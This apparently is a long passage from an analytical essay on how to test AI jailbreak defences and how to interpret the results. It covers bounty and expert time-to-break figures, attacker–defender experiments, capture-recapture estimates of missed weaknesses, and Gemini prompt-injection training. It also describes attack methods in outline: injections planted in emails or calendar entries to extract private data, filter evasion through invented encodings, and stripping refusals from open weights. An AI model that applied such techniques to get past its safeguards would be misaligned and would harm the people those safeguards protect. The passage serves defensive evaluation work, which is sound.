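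The rate of success therefore probably rose during the week. People had to work up through the questions, and they learned what the classifiers would block as they went. The prizes may have attracted better attackers or led existing ones to try harder. If people also put in more hours towards the end, that would explain part of the pattern.

Later trials give a rough idea of how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues set participants eight questions and compared the original pair of classifiers with a newer design that reads the request and the answer together. Participants found four universal jailbreaks against the original design and reported that each took an average of 27 hours. They found one against the newer design, after 100 hours. A universal jailbreak counted only if its answers were at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

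A single find is weak evidence that the new design is four times as hard to break. Cunningham and colleagues preferred to count "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions. They recorded 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, a little less than half the rate. However, if the two designs were equally strong, there would still be roughly a one in four chance of finding two or fewer against the new one. A tester can therefore run hundreds of thousands of queries and still be unsure which of two good defences is better.

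Anthropic then tried a version that uses less compute, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. No participant in the bounty found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. But expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this version, with a lot of effort and the help of automated tools. The bounty results fairly reflected what its participants could do, but they made the defence look stronger against the best attackers than it was.

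Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the last version in the paper without finding a universal jailbreak of that standard. By the same arithmetic as before, the true rate could still be as high as one about every 570 hours.

### Hours of expert work

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons and similar misuse in two leading models. The models, which are unnamed, were released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The experts needed 10 minutes for the older model, because a publicly known attack worked on it, and more than seven hours for the newer one, which required a new, complicated attack. The attacks were about equally effective, with success rates of 98% on the older model and 89% on the newer one.

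Xander Davies, who leads this work at AISI, calls time "a pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. One reason is that each figure comes from one success by one team. If successes came at random at a constant rate, one success after seven hours would be consistent with an average of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours per success. The figures also measure slightly different things, because the 10 minutes was the time taken to apply an attack that somebody else had already found.

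The attackers also keep improving. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. This makes the rise from minutes to hours more impressive, because the later team had more experience. It also means a developer can't compare this year's figure with last year's as if equally skilled attackers had tested both models.

The time needed to get past a model's defences varies widely between models on sale at the same time. For biological misuse, AISI's experts needed 30 minutes with one recent model and five hours with another company's. A model that took five hours for biological misuse took 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI thinks these differences come mainly from how much work companies put into their defences, and it found almost no relation between a model's capability and how well it resisted attack.

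If a model breaks in minutes, the length of the review hardly matters, because the developer learns everything important on the first morning. If a break takes a skilled team several days, one team might find one or two in a two-week review, or none, depending largely on luck. A better defence therefore needs a longer test before a clean result means much.

AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. This is somewhat reassuring if a developer is worried about amateurs working alone, but less so if experts publish their attacks, because amateurs then need only enough time to copy them.

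### Trying again and trying better

Extra time could help attackers simply by giving them more attempts, or by letting them learn from failed ones. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, separates these two effects. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one AI model tries to make another break a particular rule, for instance by putting a confidential code in a reply. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers everything it has tried, while the defender starts each one with no memory of the others, like a chatbot whose user keeps opening new conversations.

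The researchers used the same three models as attackers and defenders in 945 contests. The table shows the share that the attackers won.

| Defender | Won in the first round | Won within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The share was still rising when the contests ended, so a higher limit would have produced more wins. Jain and colleagues then ran three of the scenarios with two kinds of attacker, both with 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none. In this experiment, extra rounds helped almost entirely because attackers could learn from earlier ones.

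An attacker who learns is more dangerous in the tenth hour than in the first, which is a problem for the constant-rate assumption. Extra time may help the attacker less if the defender learns too. When the defender could also remember earlier rounds, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31% of contests. A real service could do something similar by looking at all of a user's recent conversations together, though an attacker might respond by opening several accounts.

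These are small experiments on artificial tasks, with no real tools or consequences, and most pairs of models were tested together only five times in each scenario. But their results are consistent with Anthropic's demo, where attackers succeeded only late on, but then did so several times.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) show that skill can matter even more than the number of attempts. Each model faced 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random from 67 known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500 combinations from the same techniques.

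| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

A jailbreak counted if it was universal in just one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. An attack chosen by the expert was 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak for Grok, and 26 times as likely for Gemini. One expert hour could therefore be worth many hours of unguided search, so a report that gives only the total hours leaves out essential information about whether an expert chose the attacks.

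For the two models that withstood the attacks, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak in this way, if one exists. A criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could easily afford that, though it is a lot for a teenager.

The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, which would be about 300,000 jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failed attempts are stronger evidence, because his choices did much better than random ones on the weaker models.

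Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, because running them against every model would have been too expensive. They say such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The $14,000 is therefore the cost of using random search, a fairly crude method. An attacker with a better method might pay less or succeed where random search never would.

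### Longer periods in ordinary software

AI companies seldom leave a defence unchanged for long, so evidence about what attackers find over several years has to come from ordinary software. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark and colleagues found that the first security flaw in a new release tended to take longer to appear than the second took to follow it, which they called the "honeymoon effect". They thought this happened because attackers need time to learn a program before they can find its weaknesses. Anthropic's five quiet days look like a very short example of the same effect.

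Other flaws stay hidden for much longer. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a report by the research organisation RAND, studied flaws that their finders had kept secret, and found that these often survived for years before anyone else disclosed them. People who collect such flaws may prefer ones that others are unlikely to find, so the typical flaw may not last as long. Still, a test of a few weeks would have missed most of the flaws that lasted for years.

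The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson offered a model of how the rate of finds changes as people test a system and repair it. A simple version starts with many flaws, some easy to find and some very hard. If testers find a particular flaw at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that it survives $t$ hours of testing is $e^{-\lambda t}$. After the test, that flaw adds $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to the expected rate of new finds. Suppose the flaws spread evenly over all levels of difficulty, with $c$ flaws in every range where the rate changes by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). Adding up their contributions gives

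$$\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{c}{\lambda}\,d\lambda = \frac{c}{t}.$$

Attackers find new attacks at a rate inversely proportional to the amount of testing already done, so doubling the length of the test halves the rate at which they will succeed afterwards. The rate never reaches zero, and each further halving takes twice as much work as the last.

Predictions differ greatly depending on whether flaws are found at a constant or a falling rate. Suppose testers spend 2,000 hours looking for flaws and find seven in the second thousand, and the public then spends 10,000 hours a week looking. At a constant rate, the public would find 70 flaws every week. In Anderson's model, with the developer repairing each flaw as it appears, the public would find about 18 in the first week, 6 in the second and 4 in the third. Many of the flaws are found soon after release, when the public quickly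 does several times as much work as the testers did.

The model assumes that a repair removes a flaw for good and creates no new ones, which is too favourable to AI developers. Programmers can often repair software that well, but retraining a classifier may leave close variants of the old jailbreak working, as AISI found with GPT-5.6.

Better tools can also suddenly raise the rate at which attackers find flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI progress, counted around 2,500 disclosures of software flaws in July 2026, about five times the record from before Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Epoch AI takes this as one sign that AI has become useful for hacking. People with weaker tools had presumably missed some of those flaws for years. Attackers with stronger models could likewise find jailbreaks that get past an AI defence that has withstood long testing by people.

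### Whether access can replace time

Developers can't test for years, so they try to get more out of a few weeks of testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes giving the red team advantages that real attackers lack, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. For example, the red team might know exactly how the defences work, or attack a version with looser settings.

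If inside access makes testers ten times as fast, then 2,000 hours of their work match 20,000 hours of an outsider's. In the opening example, this would lower the bound from 15 finds a week to 1.5.

However, this works only if attackers don't get the same access. If everyone becomes $k$ times as fast, $t$ hours of testing in Anderson's model equal $kt$ hours of ordinary effort, so the rate of finds per hour of ordinary effort falls to $c/(kt)$. But attackers also do $k$ hours of ordinary effort in each actual hour, which brings the rate back up to $c/t$. Anderson therefore argued that, under ideal conditions, opening a system to inspection helps attackers and defenders equally. A developer who uses inside access to shorten a test is then relying on secrecy afterwards, and loses part of the benefit if the policy wording leaks a month after launch.

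It is also hard to know how large $k$ is. Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON succeeded more often with information about the defence than without it, but the difference in success rates doesn't show how much time the information saved. A developer could measure this by giving two similar teams a version of the defence that both can break, letting only one team see the inside information, and comparing how many hours each team needs. Without this measurement, claiming that a month of privileged testing equals a year of ordinary attack is guesswork. Shah and colleagues say that red teaming can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research.

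Loosening the defence is easier to interpret. If the developer raises a classifier's threshold for the test, so that it blocks less, every attack that gets past the normal setting also gets past the looser one. Finding nothing at the looser setting is therefore better evidence than finding nothing at the normal one. If testers do find an attack, they have to try it again at the normal setting to learn whether it matters. The developer could also record how long testers take to break the defence at several settings, and use the trend to estimate how long the normal one would take to break. The estimate would be rough, but she could make it even if nobody has broken the version that users will get.

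More computing power can also substitute for some kinds of effort. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, by Davies and colleagues at AISI, automates the search for attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see. Claudini, another recent project, also automates attack search. With tools like these, a developer can try a great many attacks in a short time.

FAR.AI's results suggest that low-effort automated searches can locate a defence's weak points. On Grok and Gemini, random attacks nearly always did best in the same fields as the expert, though their results greatly understated how weak the defences were there. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 was less encouraging, since AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks after a very large automated search.

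Neither access nor computing power guarantees that anyone will have the right idea. SIKE's reviewers could read the whole design, yet nobody found the attack that broke it for eleven years. A short review can, however, bring in people who think differently from one another. When Jain and colleagues combined the results of three attacking models, they had between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model produced. This shows that different attackers found different attacks, but it doesn't prove that variety is better than persistence, because the three models together also had three times as many attempts.

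Shah and colleagues also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the defence, so that they don't share the same blind spots. A developer with a fixed number of paid hours is probably better off splitting them among several independent teams than giving them all to one, provided each team has enough time to get past the early period when it finds little.

### Open-weight models

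The maker of an open-weight model can't give testers more access than attackers have, because anyone can download the model. Attackers can also work for as long as they like on their own computers, where nobody can monitor their attempts or close their accounts.

Under these conditions, a low rate of finds isn't good enough. Suppose the true rate were a hundredth of the upper bound in the opening example, or one find in about 67,000 hours. If the public spent 10,000 hours a week on the model, somebody would find a jailbreak after about seven weeks on average. The developer could then repair the fault on a hosted service, but the jailbreak would keep working on downloaded copies for as long as people used them.

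Current open-weight models usually fail much sooner than that. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model. When the testers asked directly for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, the model refused every time. They then tried three attacks, which took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. Each succeeded on at least 98% of the harmful requests in every field. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

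The 15-minute attack was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. DeepSeek could have found this weakness before release by trying old jailbreaks for 15 minutes, without a longer review.

Struppek and colleagues ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, so they didn't make use of access to the weights. According to the AI Security Institute, someone with a copy of the weights can cheaply train away the model's refusals and leave out any separate classifiers. Its experts needed about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

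A longer test before release would do little about this, because how long a model's refusals withstood clever prompts hardly matters if an attacker can remove them altogether. Some researchers have therefore tried to make models tamper-resistant, so that they stay safe even after someone retrains them. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and a jailbreak can't extract it. AISI cites early evidence from a 2025 paper, *Deep Ignorance*, that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills without damaging its useful ones. It adds that nobody yet knows how precise or effective the method can be in practice.

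Removing knowledge after training has proved harder. Shah and colleagues say that deleting a dangerous ability altogether would be ideal, but that researchers haven't managed to do it reliably and that it might damage legitimate uses too much.

If the training data has been filtered, an attacker has to teach the model the missing ability, which takes suitable material, some expertise and computing time. Testers can measure how much it takes by trying to restore the ability in the finished weights and recording what they needed. They have to test the exact version the developer plans to publish, and report to her before she publishes it, because she can't act on the result afterwards. The result will become outdated as computing gets cheaper and the missing material becomes easier to find, so she should ask for a wide safety margin.

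Open-weight models also limit how long a hosted defence is useful. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If open models keep catching up at that pace, and their defences stay as weak as DeepSeek's, an attacker who can't break a hosted model can wait and use an open one instead. The delay still helps, because it gives companies time to repair software and governments time to prepare for the new ability. But a hosted defence that would take attackers three years to break may protect the public little better than one that would take them a year, unless the makers of open models find a way to keep the same ability out of theirs.

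## What a test of an unfinished defence says about the version that ships

A developer who tests a defence early usually changes it before launch, so the version she ships isn't the one the testers attacked. Her changes may have created a weakness that nobody has looked for. Because she made them in response to particular attacks, those attacks may fail on the new version even if it is hardly any stronger against others.

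### The final version of GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in spring 2026, had much the same layers of defence as its successor, GPT-5.6. Because GPT-5.5 was better at hacking than earlier models, OpenAI also began blocking large automated searches for software flaws, except those run by users it had verified as defenders.

AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It produced forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model takes many steps. OpenAI then updated the defences several times. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't check whether the final defences worked.

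According to The Decoder, the deployed version had this problem, which would be more serious because it would have affected ordinary users too. OpenAI refers only to the version it gave AISI and doesn't explain what was wrong with it.

The six-hour figure therefore applies to a defence that OpenAI changed before launch. The launched version may have been much stronger, or a skilled team may have needed only another six hours to break it. The one result OpenAI reports for the final version is that it blocked all the verified, high-severity cybersecurity jailbreaks found by other outside testers, which shows only that it had closed known gaps. AISI broke each repaired version of GPT-5.6 that it tested, so I doubt the updates to GPT-5.5 would have delayed AISI for long.

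A developer can catch many configuration problems before testers start by sending the test version a few requests that each layer should block and checking that each layer blocks them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave testers a special connection that behaved like the public product but showed them extra information. Such a connection differs from the product by design, so someone has to confirm that the defences behind it are the same as the product's.

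A product name is also a poor way to identify the tested system. OpenAI updates its models after launch, and warns that when a new system card includes figures for an older model, they come from a recent version of that model and may differ from those first published. A useful test report would list the exact versions of the model and classifiers, and the settings.

### Which changes need a new test

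After any change, a developer can run a regression test, which replays old attacks to check that repaired faults haven't come back. This takes little effort, but it can't find new attacks. The developer needs people or programs to search for those on the changed version.

A sensible way to choose between them is to ask whether the change could let through an attack that used to fail. The table applies this question to the parts of a typical defence.

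| Change | Could an attack that used to fail now work? | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter classifier threshold | No | Old attacks, and harmless requests to count false alarms |
| Looser classifier threshold | Yes | A new search, starting with attacks that the old setting only just blocked |
| Retrained classifier | Yes | Old attacks and a new search |
| New version of the assistant | Yes | Old attacks and a new search against the whole system |
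| Policy text edited, but nothing yet uses it | No | Nothing until the new text takes effect |
| Changes to the connecting software | Yes, if a layer stops working | A check of every layer, then a new search if the layers now interact differently |
| More lenient account rules | Yes, because attackers get more attempts | A new test of the account rules |

A new assistant needs a new search for attacks even if the developer meant to leave the defences alone. OpenAI monitors GPT-5.6's internal activity with classifiers that it has to train separately for each model, because the patterns of activity differ. A more capable model also isn't necessarily harder to attack. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that Google DeepMind had tested successive versions of its Gemini models since early 2024 without seeing robustness improve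 with capability. Some of the more capable models were easier to attack because they were better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

OpenAI's figures for refusals show that a new version can do better on one test and worse on another. On difficult cybersecurity conversations drawn from real use, GPT-5.4 followed OpenAI's policy 96.4% of the time, compared with 92.8% for GPT-5.5. On artificial examples, the rate rose slightly, from 97.3% to 97.5%. A developer who had rerun only the artificial examples would have missed the drop on real conversations.

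Adding a filter can sometimes help attackers. In the SaTML competition, where teams tried to extract secrets from one another's chatbots, some attackers used a defence to check their guesses. The chatbot could respond differently when an answer contained the real secret, so attackers could confirm a guess without using up a scored attempt. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that developers should consider how a filter affects the whole system.

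Replaying a long conversation is also less reliable than replaying a single prompt. Attackers write their later messages in response to the model's replies. If a new version replies differently, the old messages may no longer make sense, and the attack can fail even though the defence is no better. In the competition, about 15% of the successful chats contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with about 6% of the unsuccessful ones.

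Google DeepMind keeps the programs that produce attacks as well as the attacks themselves. It runs these programs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini, and they search for a new attack each time. Shi and colleagues found that testing by hand couldn't keep up with development. A developer could run such programs after every significant change and reserve human testers for larger changes.

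### How Common Criteria treats changed products

Makers of conventional security products face the same problem. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate products and member governments recognise one another's certificates. Each certificate covers a particular version. In March 2025, for example, the American scheme extended one product's certificate from patch level 0.3 to patch level 0.4 (CCEVS, *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0*, 2025).

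CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out what happens when a certified product changes. Even moving the same software to different hardware can count as a change. The developer runs regression tests, works out which parts of the earlier evaluation the change affects, and writes an impact analysis. The authority that issued the certificate then decides whether the change is minor or major.

If the change is minor, the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate and publishes a report. This is called "maintenance" in the rules. After a major change, independent evaluators have to analyse and test the product again, reusing earlier results where they can. If the new version passes, it gets its own certificate and becomes the baseline for judging later changes.

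A product that hasn't changed at all can also go through a "re-assessment", in which evaluators repeat the analysis of its weaknesses using attacks discovered since the original test. Maintenance doesn't include this step, so a developer can show that a patch did no damage without learning whether the product withstands newer attacks. This distinction is at least as important for AI, where new jailbreaks appear constantly.

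CCDB has since issued a newer edition of the rules, published in Japanese as *保証継続* (2024). Japan's certification body, IPA, also requires developers who make several small changes in a row to consider the total difference from the version originally certified, as well as the difference from the previous version. An AI developer who adjusts a classifier every week could make fifty changes in a year that each look minor, and end up with a defence that nobody has properly tested.

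The scheme relies on people being able to judge what a change does. This can be difficult even for conventional products, and smart-card evaluators have a separate guide, JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices*. It is usually much harder with a neural network. An engineer can read a ten-line patch and see which functions it affects, but she can learn almost nothing about which attacks two classifiers will each stop by comparing their weights. Most retraining would therefore have to count as a major change, and a developer who retrains often couldn't wait for a full evaluation every time.

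AI developers could still copy the way Common Criteria divides responsibility, in which the developer argues that a change is minor but somebody else decides whether it is. OpenAI made its updates to GPT-5.5 after a universal jailbreak, and a certification authority would probably have wanted a new test before extending an earlier approval to cover them.

### How many weaknesses the testers missed

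Even if the shipped version differs from the tested one only in its repairs, and every repair works, the developer still needs to know how many weaknesses the testers missed. She can roughly estimate that number with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose two teams separately test the same version of a defence. Team A finds 30 weaknesses, team B finds 20, and 6 are on both lists. Team A therefore found 6 of team B's 20, or 30%. If team B's list is a fair sample of all the weaknesses, team A found about 30% of the total as well, which makes the total about 100. In general, if the teams find $n_A$ and $n_B$ weaknesses and share $m$, the estimate is

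$$N \approx \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{30 \times 20}{6} = 100.$$

Together the teams know of $30 + 20 - 6 = 44$ weaknesses. The developer repairs all 44 and replays the attacks as a regression test. Every attack fails, but about 56 weaknesses remain. Team B found a fifth of the original 100, so a new team of similar skill might find about a fifth of the remaining 56, or 11.

The estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. If there are 100 weaknesses and the teams work independently, the overlap will usually be somewhere between 3 and 9. An overlap of 3 would give an estimate of 200, and an overlap of 9 would give 67. The developer can be fairly confident that many weaknesses remain, but 56 is only a rough estimate of how many.

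The method also assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If there were another 100 weaknesses too obscure for either team to find in the time available, the teams' lists wouldn't change, and the estimate would still be 100. Teams with similar methods also tend to miss the same weaknesses, so it's safer to treat their result as a minimum.

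The estimate can be too high if the teams divide up the work. If one team looks for ways to get help with hacking and the other for ways to get help with biology, they may find no weaknesses in common, even if there are few to find. A bounty that pays only the first person to report each weakness has a similar effect, because people have little reason to report duplicates.

Counting weaknesses also requires deciding which attacks exploit the same one. The SaTML attackers extracted secrets in 5,461 chats, which began with 1,548 different messages. If we compare only the first 20 characters of those messages, the number falls to 408. None of these counts is obviously the right number of weaknesses, and the largest is 13 times the smallest. For jailbreaks, counting broad techniques probably makes the most sense, since an attacker can reword a single prompt endlessly.

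Finally, both teams have to attack the same version. If the developer repairs team A's 30 weaknesses before team B begins, team B can't find any of them. The overlap falls to zero, and the formula gives no answer. To make this estimate, the developer has to delay her repairs until both teams have finished.

### What happened when Google retrained Gemini

The example assumes that each repair stops only the attack it was made for. A good repair should do more, and Shi and colleagues' work on Gemini gives some evidence of how much more. They studied prompt injection. In their main tests, the attacker planted instructions in an email or calendar entry to try to make Gemini send him private information, such as the user's passport number.

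The researchers used several attack programs to produce thousands of successful injections against Gemini 2.0. They paired each injection with a response in which the model ignored the hidden instructions and did what the user had asked, then used these pairs in training Gemini 2.5. The pairs included injections in emails but none in calendar entries, so the researchers could check whether Gemini 2.5 had also learned to ignore injections in a tool left out of the training.

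The first test replayed 1,799 old attack prompts built around five tools that the training had left out. These prompts had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0, but succeeded 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The effect of the training clearly extended beyond the tools it had covered.

The researchers then used three of their programs to search for new injections against Gemini 2.5. TAP repeatedly rewrites its most promising attempts, using only Gemini's responses. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes injections and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make success more likely. The table shows how often the best injection from each program obtained the passport number in conversations that weren't used in the search.

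| Program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, the attacks' success rate fell by about 47 percentage points. The training stopped almost all of Beam Search's strings of random text, but TAP's ordinary sentences still worked nearly every time in the calendar test. TAP also needed half as many queries to find its best calendar injection, 2,160 to Gemini 2.5 compared with 4,320 to Gemini 2.0.

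Shi and colleagues say that without the new searches, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. I agree, although the gap between 18% and 94.6% makes the problem look bigger than it is. The 18% is an average over many old prompts and several tools, while the 94.6% is for the best injection from the best program in one scenario. The fairest comparison is within the calendar column, where TAP's success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

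It is hard to say why the training helped so unevenly. TAP did much worse with email than with the calendar, which the training had left out. That fits the idea that the model had learned mainly about the tools in its training. But the other two programs lost more ground with the calendar. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably made it more susceptible to attacks written in natural language, which would have offset part of the training's benefit.

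The same three programs supplied the attacks for both the training and the test, so the results show how the repairs held up against new injections from familiar programs. Shi and colleagues accept that the training may also give some protection against unknown kinds of attack, but say nobody can measure how much.

Their results also show that a developer who tests only part of a defence can badly underestimate the finished system. Gemini 2.5 on its own did badly against TAP in the calendar test, but adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate to 6.2%. The same warning had cut it to 10.8% with Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection came from the warning. The warning may not work as well in a real product, where users sometimes want the model to share private information. The researchers also suspect that it works better in their simple test than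 against more complicated attacks.

### What happened when strangers attacked finished defences

The SaTML competition tested what happens when people build a defence against the attacks they can think of, then hand it to others. In the first phase, teams could try as many versions as they liked and talk to them to see whether the secret leaked, but then had to choose a final version. The organisers received 72 defences from 39 teams and rejected 28 after testing whether the chatbots could still handle ordinary requests.

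Attackers could practise on the remaining 44 defences without limit, using random secrets. They then had to extract a fixed secret from each defence, with ten guesses and a lower score for every extra chat. Because the defences were frozen, whatever an attacker learned in practice still applied in the scored attempts.

The designers of all three winning defences prepared by adding decoy secrets. One team expected attackers to ask for the first secret in the instructions, so it labelled a decoy as the first. Another wrote a filter that caught the secret in its original form and in three common encodings. Blocking those three did little to stop other encodings, and attackers got around filters like this one by having the model spell out the secret in a form they had invented.

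The published data include 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence, and the attackers extracted the secret in 610 of them. On average, about 27 teams attacked each defence and about 14 extracted its secret. Every defence failed against at least one team, but a designer who picked one of its attackers at random to check the final version would have had a nearly even chance of picking a team that found nothing. A paid team would probably do better, since some of the unsuccessful teams may have made only a casual attempt.

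The competition doesn't show how much the designers' own testing helped, because the data cover only the attack phase. The task was also narrow, since designers had to protect a six-character secret using GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which they couldn't retrain. But protecting six known characters is easier than recognising every dangerous answer about chemistry.

### Fresh testers, withheld attacks and a short freeze

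One remedy is to have a new team attack the repaired version. In the capture-recapture example, the first two teams' attacks would all have failed against that version, but a third team might have found 11 more weaknesses. The returning testers that OpenAI prefers are most useful while the defence is still changing, but for the last test the developer would do better to add people who did not help shape the repairs.

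A new team is of limited use if it relies on the same published attacks as the old one. Developers might find good attackers among people who build defences for other companies. In the SaTML competition, two of the three teams that won prizes for attacking had also won prizes for their defences.

Another remedy is to withhold some of the known attacks from the developer making the repairs. Suppose the two teams tell her about 30 of their 44 weaknesses and hold back 14. After she repairs the 30, the testers try the other 14 on the new version. If all 14 still work, the repairs have stopped only the attacks they were made for, and about 56 unknown weaknesses probably remain. If 7 of the 14 fail, the repairs seem to stop about half of the attacks they weren't designed for, which might leave about 28 unknown weaknesses. The testers then give her the 14 so that she can repair those that still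 work before launch.

Withholding attacks takes little extra work, because the attacks already exist, but 14 is a small sample. If 7 fail, the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. The testers should also withhold whole techniques rather than attacks chosen at random, which may be near copies of those the developer has seen and so make her repairs look better than they are. Since both sets come from the same testers, a good result doesn't show how the defence would cope with attackers who think differently. Each withheld attack works only once as a test, because the developer will know about it afterwards.

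The third remedy is to stop changing the defence for a few days before the final test, then ship exactly the version tested. This would have most directly addressed the problem in the GPT-5.5 case. On the first day, AISI could have confirmed that it had the right version with every layer working, and OpenAI could have replaced a faulty one. AISI had needed only six hours to find its first jailbreak, so a few days would have been a reasonable test of whether the updates had made another much harder to find, though a stronger defence would need a longer freeze.

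If testers find something serious during a freeze, the developer has to repair it, and then nobody has tested the repaired version. This could repeat indefinitely, so before the freeze starts she should agree with the testers which repairs would require a new testing period. If she only makes a classifier stricter, she can replay the old attacks, check for false alarms and go ahead. If she retrains it, the testers should get a new period with the result. She will be under pressure to describe every late repair as small, so the testers or a regulator should have the final say on whether it needs a new testing period.

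A developer can also leave the defence as it is and release it to fewer people. OpenAI's 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 was long enough for a short freeze, but the company kept testing and repairing the defences. A developer in that position could make repairs for the first week, then freeze the defence for the second while a new team attacks it.

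## Whether a safety case can be tested before the defence is frozen

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, for launching a system. Besides presenting red-team results, she has to explain what harm she is trying to prevent, why her testers are a fair substitute for real attackers, and what she will do when somebody breaks the defence. Several of these claims don't depend on the version she ships, so reviewers can challenge them long before she freezes the defence.

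Anthropic has adopted AISI's definition, in which a safety case argues that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The definition doesn't mention versions, though a developer who changes the defence has arguably changed the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It counts training a model and adding its defences as development, so on this view a developer may need a case before the defence is finished.

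### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

In the example by Clymer and colleagues, a developer claims that her defended assistant keeps the expected harm from one kind of misuse below a set threshold. She worries about novice attackers, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need the assistant to answer, and a red team tries to get the answers. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without defences.

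For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the defence. Clymer and colleagues call this a "safeguard evasion cost" curve. The developer combines the curves and extends the trend beyond the period she has tested.

The evaluator measures the effect of account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. During the main test, she tells a tester when he would have been banned and adds the time he would have needed to get a new account to his recorded time. A second team measures that delay by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. She has to run this second test only once for a given set of checks.

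The curve shows how much work an attack takes, and an "uplift model" converts this into risk. Let $a$ be the number of people who make a serious attempt each year and $D$ the expected damage if one succeeds. Let $f(t)$ describe how much time these people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after spending time $t$. The expected damage per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

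The developer calculates $R$ with the defended assistant available and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the risk that her product adds. To find $p(t)$ for the defended assistant, she starts with the curve for an undefended one and adds the time spent on evasion:

$$p_{\text{defended}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{undefended}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests, $Q$ is the number an attacker would make per day without defences, and $E(r)$ is the extra time he needs to get $r$ answers past the defences. With the defended assistant, he has the same chance of success but reaches it later.

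Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and would ask for five a day, so he would get them all from an undefended assistant in 20 days. The red team finds that evading the defence would add 60 days. Twenty people try each year, and those who finish succeed 10% of the time. The table uses invented figures for how many people would persist long enough to finish.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes per year |
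|---|---|---|---|
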